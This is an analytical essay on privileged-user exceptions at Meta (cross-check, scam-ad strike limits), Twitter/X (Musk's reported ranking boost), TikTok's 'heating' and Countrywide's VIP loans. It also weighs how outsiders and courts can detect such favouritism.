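The 13,500 figure covers only the United States, which explains some of the gap between it and 5.8 million, but not most of it. If both counts measured the same thing, only about one listed user in 430 would have been in the United States. The Oversight Board later found that the United States and Canada together had a fifth of all listed entities. A fifth of 5.8 million is more than a million, and those entries can't nearly all have been in Canada.

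The two counts therefore probably use different definitions. The Journal counted everyone the program nominally covered. Rijo describes the 13,500 as accounts whose posts cross-check sent to extra review before enforcement. That group may have been much smaller, since so few of the promised reviews took place. Meta had also just restricted who could add names, and if it removed many old entries around then, that would also have lowered the November count.

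This uncertainty also affects the claim that the list grew 59-fold. The arithmetic is correct, but if the 2020 number used a narrower definition, part of the growth came from a change in what Meta counted. By the Board's figures, the American part of the list was about 132,000 (a fifth of 660,000). It would therefore have grown up to tenfold in the 11 months after November 2020, just after Meta had made it harder to add names. That is possible, but a change of definition seems more likely.

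Comparing the two later counts is safer, because both seem to cover accounts that routinely get extra review. The American list in 2025 was about a fifth longer than the whole list Meta reported for 2021, so cross-check appears to have grown considerably after the Oversight Board criticised it. Meta's cuts to its "enforcement exemption list" are consistent with this growth if, as the name suggests, the accounts on that list escaped penalties altogether. Meta may have moved away from exempting users while giving extra review to many more.

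A longer list is not necessarily worse, because the Board wanted Meta to cover more journalists and human rights defenders, and adding thousands of local reporters would not favour the powerful. The totals do not show how many of the 799,000 entries were reporters and how many were advertisers.

The 2025 figure also can't show that the statements the jury considered were false when Facebook made them, because they date from 2010 to 2021. But the list had 13,500 entries in 2020, which is within that period, and even a list of that size contradicts a promise to make no exceptions.

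### The verdict and how the jury counted violations

On 25 September, the jury ruled on statements by Zuckerberg, the former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and other executives in five categories: users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of the rules, and the investigation Facebook promised after Cambridge Analytica. Jurors found willful violations in all five and sided with the state on 31 of 34 questions. The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) reports that the verdict covered 26 misleading representations and five unconscionable practices. These total 31, so the jury probably answered one question per statement and one per category.

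Meta won on some claims. Schuettler reports that jurors found no proof that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19. But they also found violations in the misinformation and hate speech categories, so they must have rejected only some of the state's claims on those subjects.

The total of 43,899,720 deceptive-practice violations is neither a number of victims nor a number of posts. It comes from adding up the expected audience of each statement:

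V = a₁ + a₂ + … + a₂₆

where aᵢ is the number of New Mexicans whom statement i could be expected to reach. The average is about 1.7 million per statement, in a state of just over two million people. One resident can therefore appear in the total as many as 26 times.

The size of the penalty depends on how widely Facebook spread its statements, not on how many accounts cross-check covered, so it doesn't measure how much favouritism there was.

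It is also impossible to say exactly how much of the penalty relates to equal enforcement. The Cambridge Analytica investigation alone accounts for more than 18.1 million violations, or 41% of the total, which leaves at most 25.8 million for the other four categories. Dividing the $25 billion evenly among all the violations puts those four categories together at less than $14.7 billion. That amount also covers data control, misinformation and hate speech, so the part for equal enforcement is probably much smaller.

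State law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, and Mathew ruled that the maximum was justified. That came to $219.5 billion, but he reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Meta had proposed $3.45 billion (about $79 per violation), and the state had proposed between $35 billion and $40 billion (roughly $800 to $910 per violation). The judge noted that the deceptive statements spanned more than 11 years and that many came from Zuckerberg and Sandberg. He described the statements as "systematically broadcast", according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

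Rijo reports that the longest passage of the written judgment concerns cross-check. Mathew evidently took the subject seriously, although the passage's length doesn't show how much of the money was for cross-check. Some of his most specific findings were about privacy. For example, Facebook had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but it notified the users of only two apps out of thousands.

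### Meta's defence and the appeal

At trial, Meta's lawyers called the state's evidence outdated and said the company had changed its policies since 2021. This is relevant to whether a court order is needed to change Meta's behavior now, but it is a poor answer to the charge of deception, because later changes don't affect whether a statement from 2018 was false when Meta made it.

Facebook also argued that it removes 99% of content that violates its standards. Even if that is correct, it is almost no evidence that Facebook enforces its rules equally. Cross-check handled fewer than one in ten thousand of Meta's daily enforcement attempts, so Facebook could have left up every rule-breaking post by every listed user without noticeably changing the overall percentage.

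Meta's more serious argument is that the First Amendment gives it the right to manage its platforms as it thinks best. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, calling the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". The argument has some force for hate speech and misinformation. If a state can fine a platform for removing less hate speech than it promised, the platform has a reason to remove more, and some of what it removes will be lawful speech. The argument is weaker for equal enforcement, because Meta could have avoided liability by describing its lists accurately, which would not have required it to remove or keep any post.

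Meta also objected to the size of the penalty the state wanted. In a filing quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026), it said the amount would make legitimate businesses "flee New Mexico in droves". Its lawyer Matthew Nicholson argued that a massive fine would violate state and federal bans on excessive fines. He also argued that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements.

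Nicholson's last point shows a weakness in the counting method. An expected audience is an estimate, and many people in it probably never heard what Zuckerberg told a Senate committee or a newspaper. But almost nobody could prove that they relied on a promise of equal enforcement. Someone who loses an argument with a listed politician, whose abusive posts stay up, has no way to learn that the list played a part. If courts required proof of individual harm, companies could make false promises about hidden exceptions with very little risk.

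When Mathew gave his judgment on 21 October, Meta said it would appeal and was confident of winning. Torrez, the state's attorney general, expected an appeal to take three or four years. The penalty grows by 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day, until Meta pays. A higher court could reduce the amount or overturn the verdict without casting doubt on the list counts or the testimony.

### Discovery as a means of detection

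In an American civil case, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Discovery in the New Mexico case revealed the size of the American list on two dates, the chief executive's unfamiliarity with the list, and a senior official's view of which mistakes mattered more. No outside test had revealed these facts.

Outside testers could not have found the count of 799,000 by making test posts, because they would have needed the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of account holders. The Oversight Board was better placed than any tester, but it depended on Meta's willingness to answer. A witness in a lawsuit has to answer under oath, and in this case the public could watch the recording.

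Discovery is slow, however. The state sued in 2021, and the trial took place in 2026. Lawyers also need some idea of what to ask for. By the time the state questioned Zuckerberg about cross-check, Frances Haugen's leaked documents had already made the program public. Without a leak, a state has little reason to demand a list it has never heard of.

The public also sees evidence from discovery only if somebody is prepared to go to trial. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle a child-safety lawsuit by many states, and Schuettler reports that the agreement also released the company from future liability over Cambridge Analytica. New Mexico was the only state to pursue its own case. If it had joined the settlement, there would have been no trial at which to play the deposition.

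The evidence reported from the trial showed that a list existed and how long it was, but not how often a listed user's rule-breaking post stayed up when an ordinary user's identical post would have been removed. The state did not need that comparison to prove deception. A court could order a company to supply the records for it, and outsiders could make a rough estimate by running a paired test with celebrities who agreed to take part.

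New Mexico has also asked for an injunction (a court order that would govern Meta's future conduct) that would include appointing an independent monitor. Mathew postponed that decision in October and asked for further written arguments. A monitor with access to enforcement records could compare listed and ordinary users every year, but that access would depend on the terms of any order and on the appeal.

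## Promotion instead of exemption: Elon Musk's posts on Twitter and X

Comparing enforcement records will not reveal promotion, the extra reach that an operator gives to chosen users. The best-known allegation concerns Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X. In February 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had changed the ranking software to favour Musk's posts over everyone else's. Musk denied it. Outsiders have since looked for evidence in view counts, test accounts and X's published source code.

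### The reported multiplier

According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, the episode began on the night of the Super Bowl, when Musk and President Joe Biden both posted support for the Philadelphia Eagles. Biden's post got nearly 29 million impressions (times Twitter showed it to someone), while Musk's got about 9.1 million before he deleted it. Musk flew back to the San Francisco Bay Area that night, and his deputies told the engineers that they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix his engagement. About 80 people worked on the problem.

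The engineers considered several causes. Many people had blocked or muted Musk in the preceding months, which would have reduced his reach without any fault in the software. But by some internal estimates, his posts appeared only about half as often as they should have. If those estimates were right, the software did have a fault, and fixing it would have roughly doubled his reach.

According to Platformer, Twitter then went much further. By Monday afternoon, it had deployed code that let all of Musk's posts past the filters that normally select content and multiplied their ranking scores by 1,000. Employees called this a "power user multiplier", but it applied only to Musk. The code also exempted him from the rules that stop a single account from flooding the feed. By one internal estimate, over 90% of his followers now saw his posts. After users complained, Twitter kept the boost but lowered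 the multiplier to a value that Platformer did not report.

### What a constant multiplier does to a feed

A ranked feed scores each candidate post by estimating how likely a particular viewer is to engage with it, then sorts the posts by score. The table shows six posts with invented scores for a viewer who has little interest in Musk.

| Post | Ordinary score | Musk × 4 | Musk × 100 | Musk × 1,000 |
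|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's wedding photos | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A local news report | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Football highlights | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A stranger's joke | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A post by Musk | 2 | 8 | 200 | 2,000 |
| A reply by Musk | 0.5 | 2 | 50 | 500 |

Without a boost, Musk's post and reply come last. A factor of 4 lifts the post to fourth place and leaves the reply at the bottom. A factor of 100 puts both at the top, and 1,000 produces the same order. A post with score s outranks its best rival, with score R, when the multiplier m exceeds R/s. In this example, even the reply outranks the wedding photos once m exceeds 80. Lowering the factor from 1,000 could therefore have changed very little, depending on how far Twitter lowered it.

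With a multiplier of 1,000, a post by Musk comes first unless the viewer's interest in some other post is a thousand times greater. The viewer's preferences then barely affect whether Musk outranks other people, although they still determine which of his posts comes first.

The exemption from the flooding rules also matters. Suppose the feed halves an author's score with each further post, and each of Musk's many posts would ordinarily score 2. With the factor of 1,000, only six of them would appear before the wedding photos, because the seventh would score about 31. Without the halving, all of his posts would appear before the photos. Platformer reported that people opening the app that Monday found a dozen or more of his posts and replies.

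Multiplying a post's score by 1,000 doesn't necessarily get it 1,000 times the views, because the number of people scrolling limits how many it can get. Outsiders can see only the views, so they can't work out the multiplier.

### Musk's denial

Three days after the report, Musk wrote that the media had wrongly claimed his posts were "boosted above normal levels". According to *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023), Musk said that his likes and views over the previous six months, especially relative to his follower count, showed the claim was false. He added that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as primary posts. He blamed the "bogus" article on a disgruntled employee and said Twitter would sue that person. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, who wrote the article, called his account of their source "completely false" and stood by their reporting.

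Musk's wording doesn't rule out a boost. If his posts had been reaching half the people they should have, engineers could have multiplied his scores and only brought his views back to normal. Platformer put Tuesday's impressions at the high end of his recent average, which gives him some support. But a normal view count doesn't show that the posts got their views in the normal way, and a six-month comparison can easily hide a change that lasted a few days.

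The bug is a better alternative explanation. Users saw Musk's replies as well as his posts, and a bug that promoted everyone's replies would be especially noticeable for an account with nearly 129 million followers. But such a bug should also have raised the view counts of other famous people who reply a lot. Anyone with data on several accounts could have checked this.

### The impression data of 2023

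Timothy Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, tracked Musk's impressions through Twitter's API (an interface that lets outside programs request data). Nickels (2023), in *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*, reports that they rose 737% in the hours when the change reportedly took place. Musk's daily impressions nearly tripled. According to HuffPost, Graham wrote that the increase had been "sustained ever since", but he wrote this in the week of the Super Bowl, so his statement covers only a few days.

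Follower growth can't explain a jump this fast, because no account of that size multiplies its followers by eight overnight. News is harder to rule out, although Platformer's story can't have caused the rise because it appeared on Tuesday, after the rise had begun. Musk was also posting more than usual on Monday, partly to test the engineers' work, and posting more raises a daily total.

The data can't rule out the bug, because it would have taken effect at about the same time as the reported multiplier and the published figures covered only Musk. A comparison with other users who reply often might have distinguished the two explanations, but Twitter was about to end free API access, which made such follow-up work harder.

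*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides a better comparison. The researchers collected users' ranked and chronological timelines, then subtracted the number of posts by each author in the chronological timelines from the number in the ranked ones. Musk gained more from the ranking than any other account "by a wide margin", and the study period included the week of Platformer's report. If he had only gained followers or posted more often, his posts would have become more common in both timelines.

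This comparison still doesn't isolate a special rule for Musk. An engagement-based ranking is supposed to favour authors whose posts attract likes and replies, and Musk was Twitter's most prominent user. The measure is also a difference in counts, so an author who has a huge audience and posts constantly can come first without special treatment. A bug in the ranked feed would also appear in the results.

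A deliberate change remains the most likely explanation, because Platformer had documents as well as interviews and the timing of the rise in impressions matched its sources' account. The evidence for the figure of 1,000 is weaker, since only Platformer's sources support it.

### The break of July 2024

Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president on 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman tried to assassinate Trump. Graham and Mark Andrejevic of Monash University then examined whether X had begun to favour Musk's account again. Their summary, *Tech billionaire Elon Musk's social media posts have had a 'sudden boost'* (Andrejevic and Graham, 2024), compares the engagement Musk's posts received with that of other prominent political accounts from 1 January to 25 October.

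They first looked for a structural break, a date after which a series behaves differently. Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, explains that they used a method called CUSUM, or cumulative sum. In its basic form, the method adds up how far each day's figure lies above or below the average for the whole period:

Sₜ = (x₁ − x̄) + (x₂ − x̄) + … + (xₜ − x̄)

If views are low until July and high afterwards, this total falls until July and then climbs, and the turning point marks the break. The method found a break around the day of the endorsement, but it cannot show what caused the change.

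The second step was a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change in the comparison accounts from the change in Musk's:

(Musk after − Musk before) − (others after − others before)

This removes anything that affected all the accounts equally, such as an election-year rise in traffic or a new way of counting views. The result was about 6.4 million extra views per post.

That number exaggerates the difference, because Musk started from a much higher level. Suppose one account goes from 5 million views per post to 10 million, and another from 500,000 to 1 million. Both have doubled, but the formula credits the first with 4.5 million extra views. Percentages are fairer here:

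| Measure | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's growth relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 52% more |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 34% more |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 24% more |

The last column divides Musk's growth factor by that of the other accounts (for views, 2.38/1.57 is about 1.52). Musk's numbers still grew more than the others' on every measure, most clearly on views. His likes per view rose by about 20%, compared with 46% for the other accounts. This pattern would appear if X boosted his posts to people who weren't very interested in them, but also if curious newcomers came to see what Trump's new ally was writing.

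That second possibility is the study's main weakness. Subtracting the comparison accounts removes the effect of news that affected everyone equally, but the endorsement was news specifically about Musk. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the working paper never mentions the assassination attempt and uses only ten accounts. The five Democratic accounts belonged to politicians, while the Republican ones belonged to commentators and Donald Trump Jr., so the comparison groups also differed in kind.

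Gradual follower growth would not cause a sudden break, though new followers who joined because of the endorsement would add to later views. A bug that affected all accounts equally would cancel out, but one that favoured posts like Musk's would not. The ranking system could also have raised his reach without a code change. It learns from engagement, and more people liked his posts after the endorsement, so it would have shown them to more people. Andrejevic and Graham say that nobody can be sure without access to the company's inner workings.

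For *Elon Musk's tweets about politics appear in X users' feeds* (Hays, 2024), Fortune tested for the same favouritism by creating 12 new accounts with different interests, none of which followed Musk or engaged with his posts. Over five days in October 2024, his posts appeared in about 90% of the sessions, and in two-thirds of them he was among the first three posts. After Fortune clicked "not interested in Elon Musk" on one account, the number of his posts in its feed more than doubled.

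Because the accounts don't follow Musk, this design rules out follower growth as the reason they see his posts. Two former Twitter employees told Fortune that ordinary ranking would not show so much of one person, and one thought a "manual override" almost certain. But a recommendation system has little data on a new account and may default to showing it whoever is popular. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 automated test accounts on X before the election and found that the feed favoured a few very popular accounts for all users. Musk had the largest following on X, so he would benefit from this tendency even without a special rule. To tell whether he had such a rule, a tester would need to compare him with other accounts of similar size and engagement.

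A randomised experiment gives much better evidence of what a ranking system does. Graham describes one led by Germain Gauthier, which assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The ranked feed raised the share of right-leaning content by 2.9 percentage points. News and follower growth can't explain the difference, since both groups used X during the same weeks. But the experiment measured types of content, and a system can favour one type without making an exception for any user.

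### What the published code contains

On 31 March 2023, about six weeks after Platformer's report, Twitter published part of its recommendation code. *Elon Musk's tweets get their own category in Twitter's algorithm* (Capelouto, 2023) reports that readers soon found a label called "author_is_elon", along with labels for Democrats, Republicans and "power users". Haofei Wang, a senior engineering manager, told a live audience that the Musk label was "only for stats tracking purposes". Musk said he had not known about it but didn't think it was weird. Earlier in the same session, he had ordered the removal of the party labels, which executives described as old categories for tracking whether Twitter was promoting certain groups more than others.

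Wang's explanation is plausible. Companies routinely measure how a software change affects different groups of users, and a label used only for statistics doesn't alter anyone's score. But if managers use those statistics to reject every change that lowers Musk's numbers, the system will come to favour him even though no line of code multiplies his score.

Outsiders can check an explanation like Wang's by tracing where the software uses the label. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) did this with a September 2025 release, whose code labels posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for tracking metrics. They found no filter, score adjustment or model input that used it, which supports the comment. They could not determine what X does with the resulting statistics, because the programs that read them are not in the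 release.

Published code can also reveal favouritism directly. The March 2023 release multiplied the scores of users who paid for a blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them, and by 2 for viewers who didn't. Anyone could buy the checkmark, so this advantage wasn't reserved for the owner, but it shows that Twitter used multipliers that depended on the author. In the 2025 release, these boosts were gone or were in code that no longer ran.

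The absence of a boost from published code proves much less. In the 2025 release, a post's score is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the viewer will like it, reply to it and so on. All 30 weights have a default value of 0.0. If X ran the code with these values, every post's sum would be zero, so the real values must come from settings outside the release. An operator could hide a multiplier for one author in the same way, with a published default of 1, which has no effect, and a live value of 1,000.

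A preference could also be built into the ranking model, which X did not release. Bekavac and Mayer found that the model receives the author's verification status, but they could not tell how much difference this makes. They counted 13 such gaps, where code that runs depends on something the release does not contain.

Published code can also lead to false accusations. The 2025 release still contained sections from 2023 that no longer ran, including one that let verified authors skip a filter. A reader who didn't check whether that section was still in use could have accused X of a practice it had abandoned.

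This code was also updated too rarely to show what X was running in July 2024, when Musk's engagement jumped. Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantive updates after its first release, one in July 2023 and one in September 2025.

### The releases of 2026

In January 2026, X published the code for a rewritten system in which a model based on xAI's Grok ranks posts. According to PPC Land, Musk had promised to release all the code that recommends posts and advertisements, and to do so again every four weeks. The release fell short of this promise. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun calls the release "redacted". X withheld the weights for likes, replies and other actions "for security reasons", although it had disclosed such weights in 2023. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks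 for research, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed.

The next releases went further. In its May 2026 notes, X (2026) lists a version of the ranking process that outsiders can run from start to finish. In principle, a tester could use it to perform an identity swap, changing the author of a post to see whether the score changes. The result would apply to the live feed only if X used the same model and settings there.

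In July, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review, and to let outside reviewers confirm that X runs the published code, according to *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026). The following month, X added details of its model configuration, filters and core ranking system, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

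X also announced a tool that shows users whether its ranking systems have affected their account or posts. Social Media Today reports that X was testing it on a random group of accounts at least a year old. The tool could help people who suspect that X is limiting their reach, but it is less useful for finding favoured users, because each person sees only their own account. If a dozen boosted posts push someone's post from first place to thirteenth, the tool may show no restriction, because X has done nothing to that post.

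### TikTok's heating

TikTok promoted chosen posts more routinely. In Forbes' *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023), six current and former employees of TikTok and its parent company ByteDance described a practice called "heating". Staff picked a video and entered a target number of views, and the system showed the video until it reached the target. According to an internal document quoted by Search Engine Land, heated videos accounted for around 1–2% of all daily views.

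TikTok answered that it promotes some videos to diversify what people see and to introduce celebrities and new creators. It said that only a few people could approve this and that promoted videos made up about 0.002% of the videos in users' feeds, according to TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral*. Both percentages can be right if TikTok's figure is a share of videos and the internal document's is a share of views. The average heated video would then have received 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. This is a rough estimate, since the two figures may cover different countries or periods, but it shows why the small share of videos is not very reassuring.

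The reported Musk multiplier raises a post's score, but the number of views still depends on competing posts, whereas TikTok's heating sets the number of views in advance. Staff applied heating to individual videos, so it was not always a privileged-user exception. An employee who heats an unknown cook's video because it is good is making an editorial choice about content. Heating becomes a privileged-user exception when the choice depends on who made the video, and The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral* notes that staff often used it to court influencers and brands in exchange for partnerships.

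Outsiders would find heating harder to detect than a permanent boost. Graham looked for a lasting change in one account, but heating can give a single video a burst of views and then stop. Such a burst looks normal on TikTok, where unknown people regularly go viral. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Forbes that a first step would be for TikTok to disclose where and how it uses heating.

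## Large advertisers, VIP borrowers and exempt number plates

Privileged users also get exceptions in advertising, lending and toll collection. According to its internal documents, Meta let some of its biggest advertisers collect far more strikes for fraud than small ones. A special unit at the mortgage lender Countrywide cut prices for politicians and other useful contacts. California gave public employees number plates that toll agencies couldn't trace to an address, so some drivers never received a bill.

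### Meta's strikes for scam advertisers

In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series of articles based on internal documents from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces them. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its annual revenue, or $16 billion. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the estimate was too high because it included many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure.

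Meta's public rules do not mention an advertiser's size. Its Community Standards, which forbid scams, "apply to everyone", and the company says it removes rule-breaking content "as soon as we become aware of it". Both statements appear in *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), which Santa Clara County, California, filed against Meta over scam ads. Meta also says it restricts or removes accounts that "egregiously or persistently" break its policies, but doesn't say how many violations that takes.

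The internal documents do give numbers. The county took the middle two rows of this table from the Wall Street Journal, and the others come from Reuters.

| Case | Strikes for fraud before Meta acted |
|---|---|
| Small advertiser | At least 8 |
| Strikes issued by software | 8 to 32 |
| Strikes after an employee escalated the problem | 4 to 16 |
| Some "High Value Accounts" | More than 500 without a ban |

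Reuters reports that big spenders' accounts could pass 500 strikes and stay open. It is unclear whether Meta's software set a higher limit for them or managers kept declining to ban them, and Meta didn't say which in the replies that Reuters printed.

### How a threshold can replace a list

Suppose a company bans an advertiser once its strikes reach T(v), where v is the amount the advertiser spends. If T rises with v, two advertisers can run the same fraudulent ads and collect 50 strikes each, and only the smaller spender may be banned. The larger one's protection comes from the formula and changes with its spending, so someone who searched the code for a whitelist wouldn't find one. Although spending is something a user does, it belongs with follower count as part of the user's identity, because it has no bearing on whether an ad is a scam and the stated policy doesn't mention it.

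An account can also run many more fraudulent ads than its strike limit, because only the ads that the software catches count as strikes. If the software catches each fraudulent ad with probability p, an account with a limit of T strikes can run an average of T/p before it is banned. At p = 10%, that is 80 ads with a limit of 8 strikes and 5,000 with a limit of 500.

A reasonable argument for allowing large advertisers more strikes is that they run more ads, so more of their ads are flagged by mistake. If the software wrongly flags one ad in a thousand, an honest retailer will collect eight strikes after about 8,000 ads, which a large company might run quite quickly. But Meta could solve this by counting strikes as a share of ads. With a limit of 5%, the retailer would stay, since only 0.1% of its ads have strikes. An advertiser with 500 strikes on 5,000 ads would be banned, however much it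 spent.

### Certainty, penalties and revenue limits

Meta's software also estimated the probability that an advertiser was committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned the advertiser only if the estimate was at least 95%. This threshold shows how Meta weighed wrongful bans against missed fraud, although a threshold applied to everyone is not a privileged-user exception. If the estimates are accurate, a 95% threshold makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser is about 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster continue (0.95/0.05 = 19). That ratio is hard to defend when some victims lose their life savings.

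Meta charged advertisers more to win its ad auctions if they fell below the threshold but it still considered them likely scammers. These "penalty bids" depended on suspicious behaviour rather than status, but a fraudster with high enough profits could pay the penalty and keep advertising. Beijing Tengze Technology, a top-200 Meta advertiser, was one such customer. Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, and responded by charging it more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company.

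Stone said the penalties were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests after their introduction showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the penalties did some good and weren't simply a way to make more money from fraud, though they were still a much weaker response than a ban.

The revenue limit was a decision by managers, not a rule in the software. According to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions in the first half of 2025 that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. The limit also counted revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake.

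A limit like this protects large advertisers even if everyone faces the same strike threshold. Banning a thousand advertisers who would each have spent $10,000 uses up $10 million of the allowance. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 brought in $67 million a month, so losing two months of that revenue would have used up almost all of the allowance. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The removal of those four campaigns fits his account, but the manager in charge told staff to be cautious because "we have specific revenue guardrails".

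### Protected advertising agencies

Meta also had a more conventional whitelist. Facebook is blocked in China, but Chinese companies can advertise to people abroad, mostly through 11 large agencies that Meta pays a commission of roughly 10%. When software flagged an ad from one of these agencies, the ad stayed up until a person had reviewed it, which Meta called "whitelisting" or "mistake prevention". If reviewers were busy, the review could take days or never happen. The software both flagged the ad and withheld the penalty, much as in Meta's cross-check program. A Meta employee wrote that the delay gave scammers time to gain "massive impressions".

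In May 2025, Meta staff examined 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million worth of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from protected accounts. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, and a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the total. Stone said these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

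The protection was attached to the account, so agencies could rent it out. Horwitz tested the system by telling three resellers he wanted to run banned ads and paying each $30 or less to set up an account. His ads offered a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. They ran for a week and reached over 20,000 people. In an earlier test without a protected agency, Meta's systems had shut down flagged ads immediately.

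This is close to a paired test, and it doesn't require finding a privileged user who will cooperate, since anyone could buy the privilege. But Horwitz does not report running identical ads on both kinds of account. Also, his ads on the rented accounts went live within 20 minutes, so the software may never have flagged them, in which case the protection made no difference. A better test would be to run the same ads many times on both kinds of account and record which ones the software flagged.

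Outsiders can also search Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. But Meta staff ran the searches that Japanese regulators were likely to make and deleted the scam ads they found. They wrote that they wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that this is not misleading, because Meta deletes the ads from its platforms too. The deletions did protect some users, but they also meant that a regulator's search no longer gave a fair picture of the ads Meta was running.

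### The lawsuits over scam ads

Several governments have sued Meta since the Reuters articles appeared, starting with the US Virgin Islands in December 2025. The Virgin Islands Department of Licensing and Consumer Affairs' *Complaint* (2025) relies on Reuters for both the 95% threshold and the 0.15% limit, and it calls the projected $16 billion of revenue "projected profits". Santa Clara County's lawsuit also draws heavily on press reports. The lawsuits therefore do little to confirm the figures independently.

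Santa Clara wants an injunction, restitution and civil penalties. Meta disputes the county's claims and plans to fight them, according to the Mountain View Voice. On 22 October 2026 Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads, a day after the $25 billion judgment in New Mexico. Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*).

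Like New Mexico, both Santa Clara and Rhode Island accuse Meta of deceiving the public about its own conduct, which may help them get around Section 230. Meta has invoked that law in a separate case over scam ads, and the Consumer Federation of America is contesting this, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). If any of these cases reaches discovery, lawyers could ask for the strike limit at each level of spending. The answer would show whether Meta allowed the 500 strikes under a rule or case by case.

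### Countrywide's VIP borrowers

Countrywide Financial was a large American mortgage lender that Bank of America bought in 2008. In 1991 it set up a VIP unit to handle loans for its senior officials and their friends, according to the US House Oversight Committee, which investigated the unit. Employees called it Branch 850, and it had 13 full-time staff. Its written procedures offered exceptions to normal prices and to underwriting, the check on whether a borrower qualifies for a loan.

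People got into the program through personal connections. Angelo Mozilo, the chief executive, referred many of them, and staff called the borrowers "Friends of Angelo". A company lobbyist referred members of Congress and their employees. Other borrowers worked at the White House or at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

The unit's log lists 17,979 loans between January 1996 and June 2008, though it contains hundreds of duplicates and may omit some borrowers. According to Mortgage News Daily's *Oversight Committee Issues Second Report on Countrywide "VIP" Program*, hundreds of the loans went to people in Congress, the executive branch and the two mortgage companies. Those borrowers were probably a small minority, which gives some support to Mozilo's statement that he referred people "from all walks of life". Their small share doesn't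 make the loans to politicians harmless, since a lender can gain influence through only a few well-placed officials.

Countrywide usually cut VIP borrowers' upfront charges by half a point, or 0.5% of the loan, according to American Banker's *Countrywide Built Web of Influence Through VIP Program*. It also routinely waived fees of $350 to $400. A VIP with a $400,000 mortgage would have saved about $2,400. Some borrowers asked for no discount, while others got more than the usual one. Franklin Raines, a former head of Fannie Mae, got a lower interest rate as well as waived fees, according to documents cited in the House Oversight Committee's *Issa Probes Conflict Between Countrywide VIP Program Documents, Sworn Testimony* (2009).

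Countrywide also relaxed its lending standards for VIPs. DSNews reports that the company sometimes told staff to approve VIP loans "regardless of documentation or qualifying challenges". This is more serious than the discounts. Mortgage prices are often negotiable, so a cheaper loan for a friend doesn't necessarily contradict anything the lender has told the public. But documentation requirements protect whoever ends up owning the loan, and Fannie Mae bought most of the loans that Countrywide made.

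Accounts of the VIP program describe people granting the favours, with little sign of automation. Mozilo approved many of the discounts personally. A manual override like this takes a discount chosen for a particular borrower off the standard price for anyone in the same financial circumstances. If the lender stores both prices, an auditor with access to the records can find every favour, sort them by size, and ask who approved each one and why. An ordinary borrower sees only their own price and has nothing to compare it with.

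The borrowers who benefited, though, had to know about the favour, because it was supposed to win their goodwill. Robert Feinberg, who handled VIP loans, testified to the House Oversight Committee that loan officers told borrowers they were getting special prices. Countrywide also told them that Mozilo had priced their loans personally, and staff attached VIP business cards to the paperwork. This made the program harder to keep secret than a strike limit, which can protect an advertiser who doesn't know that others have a lower one.

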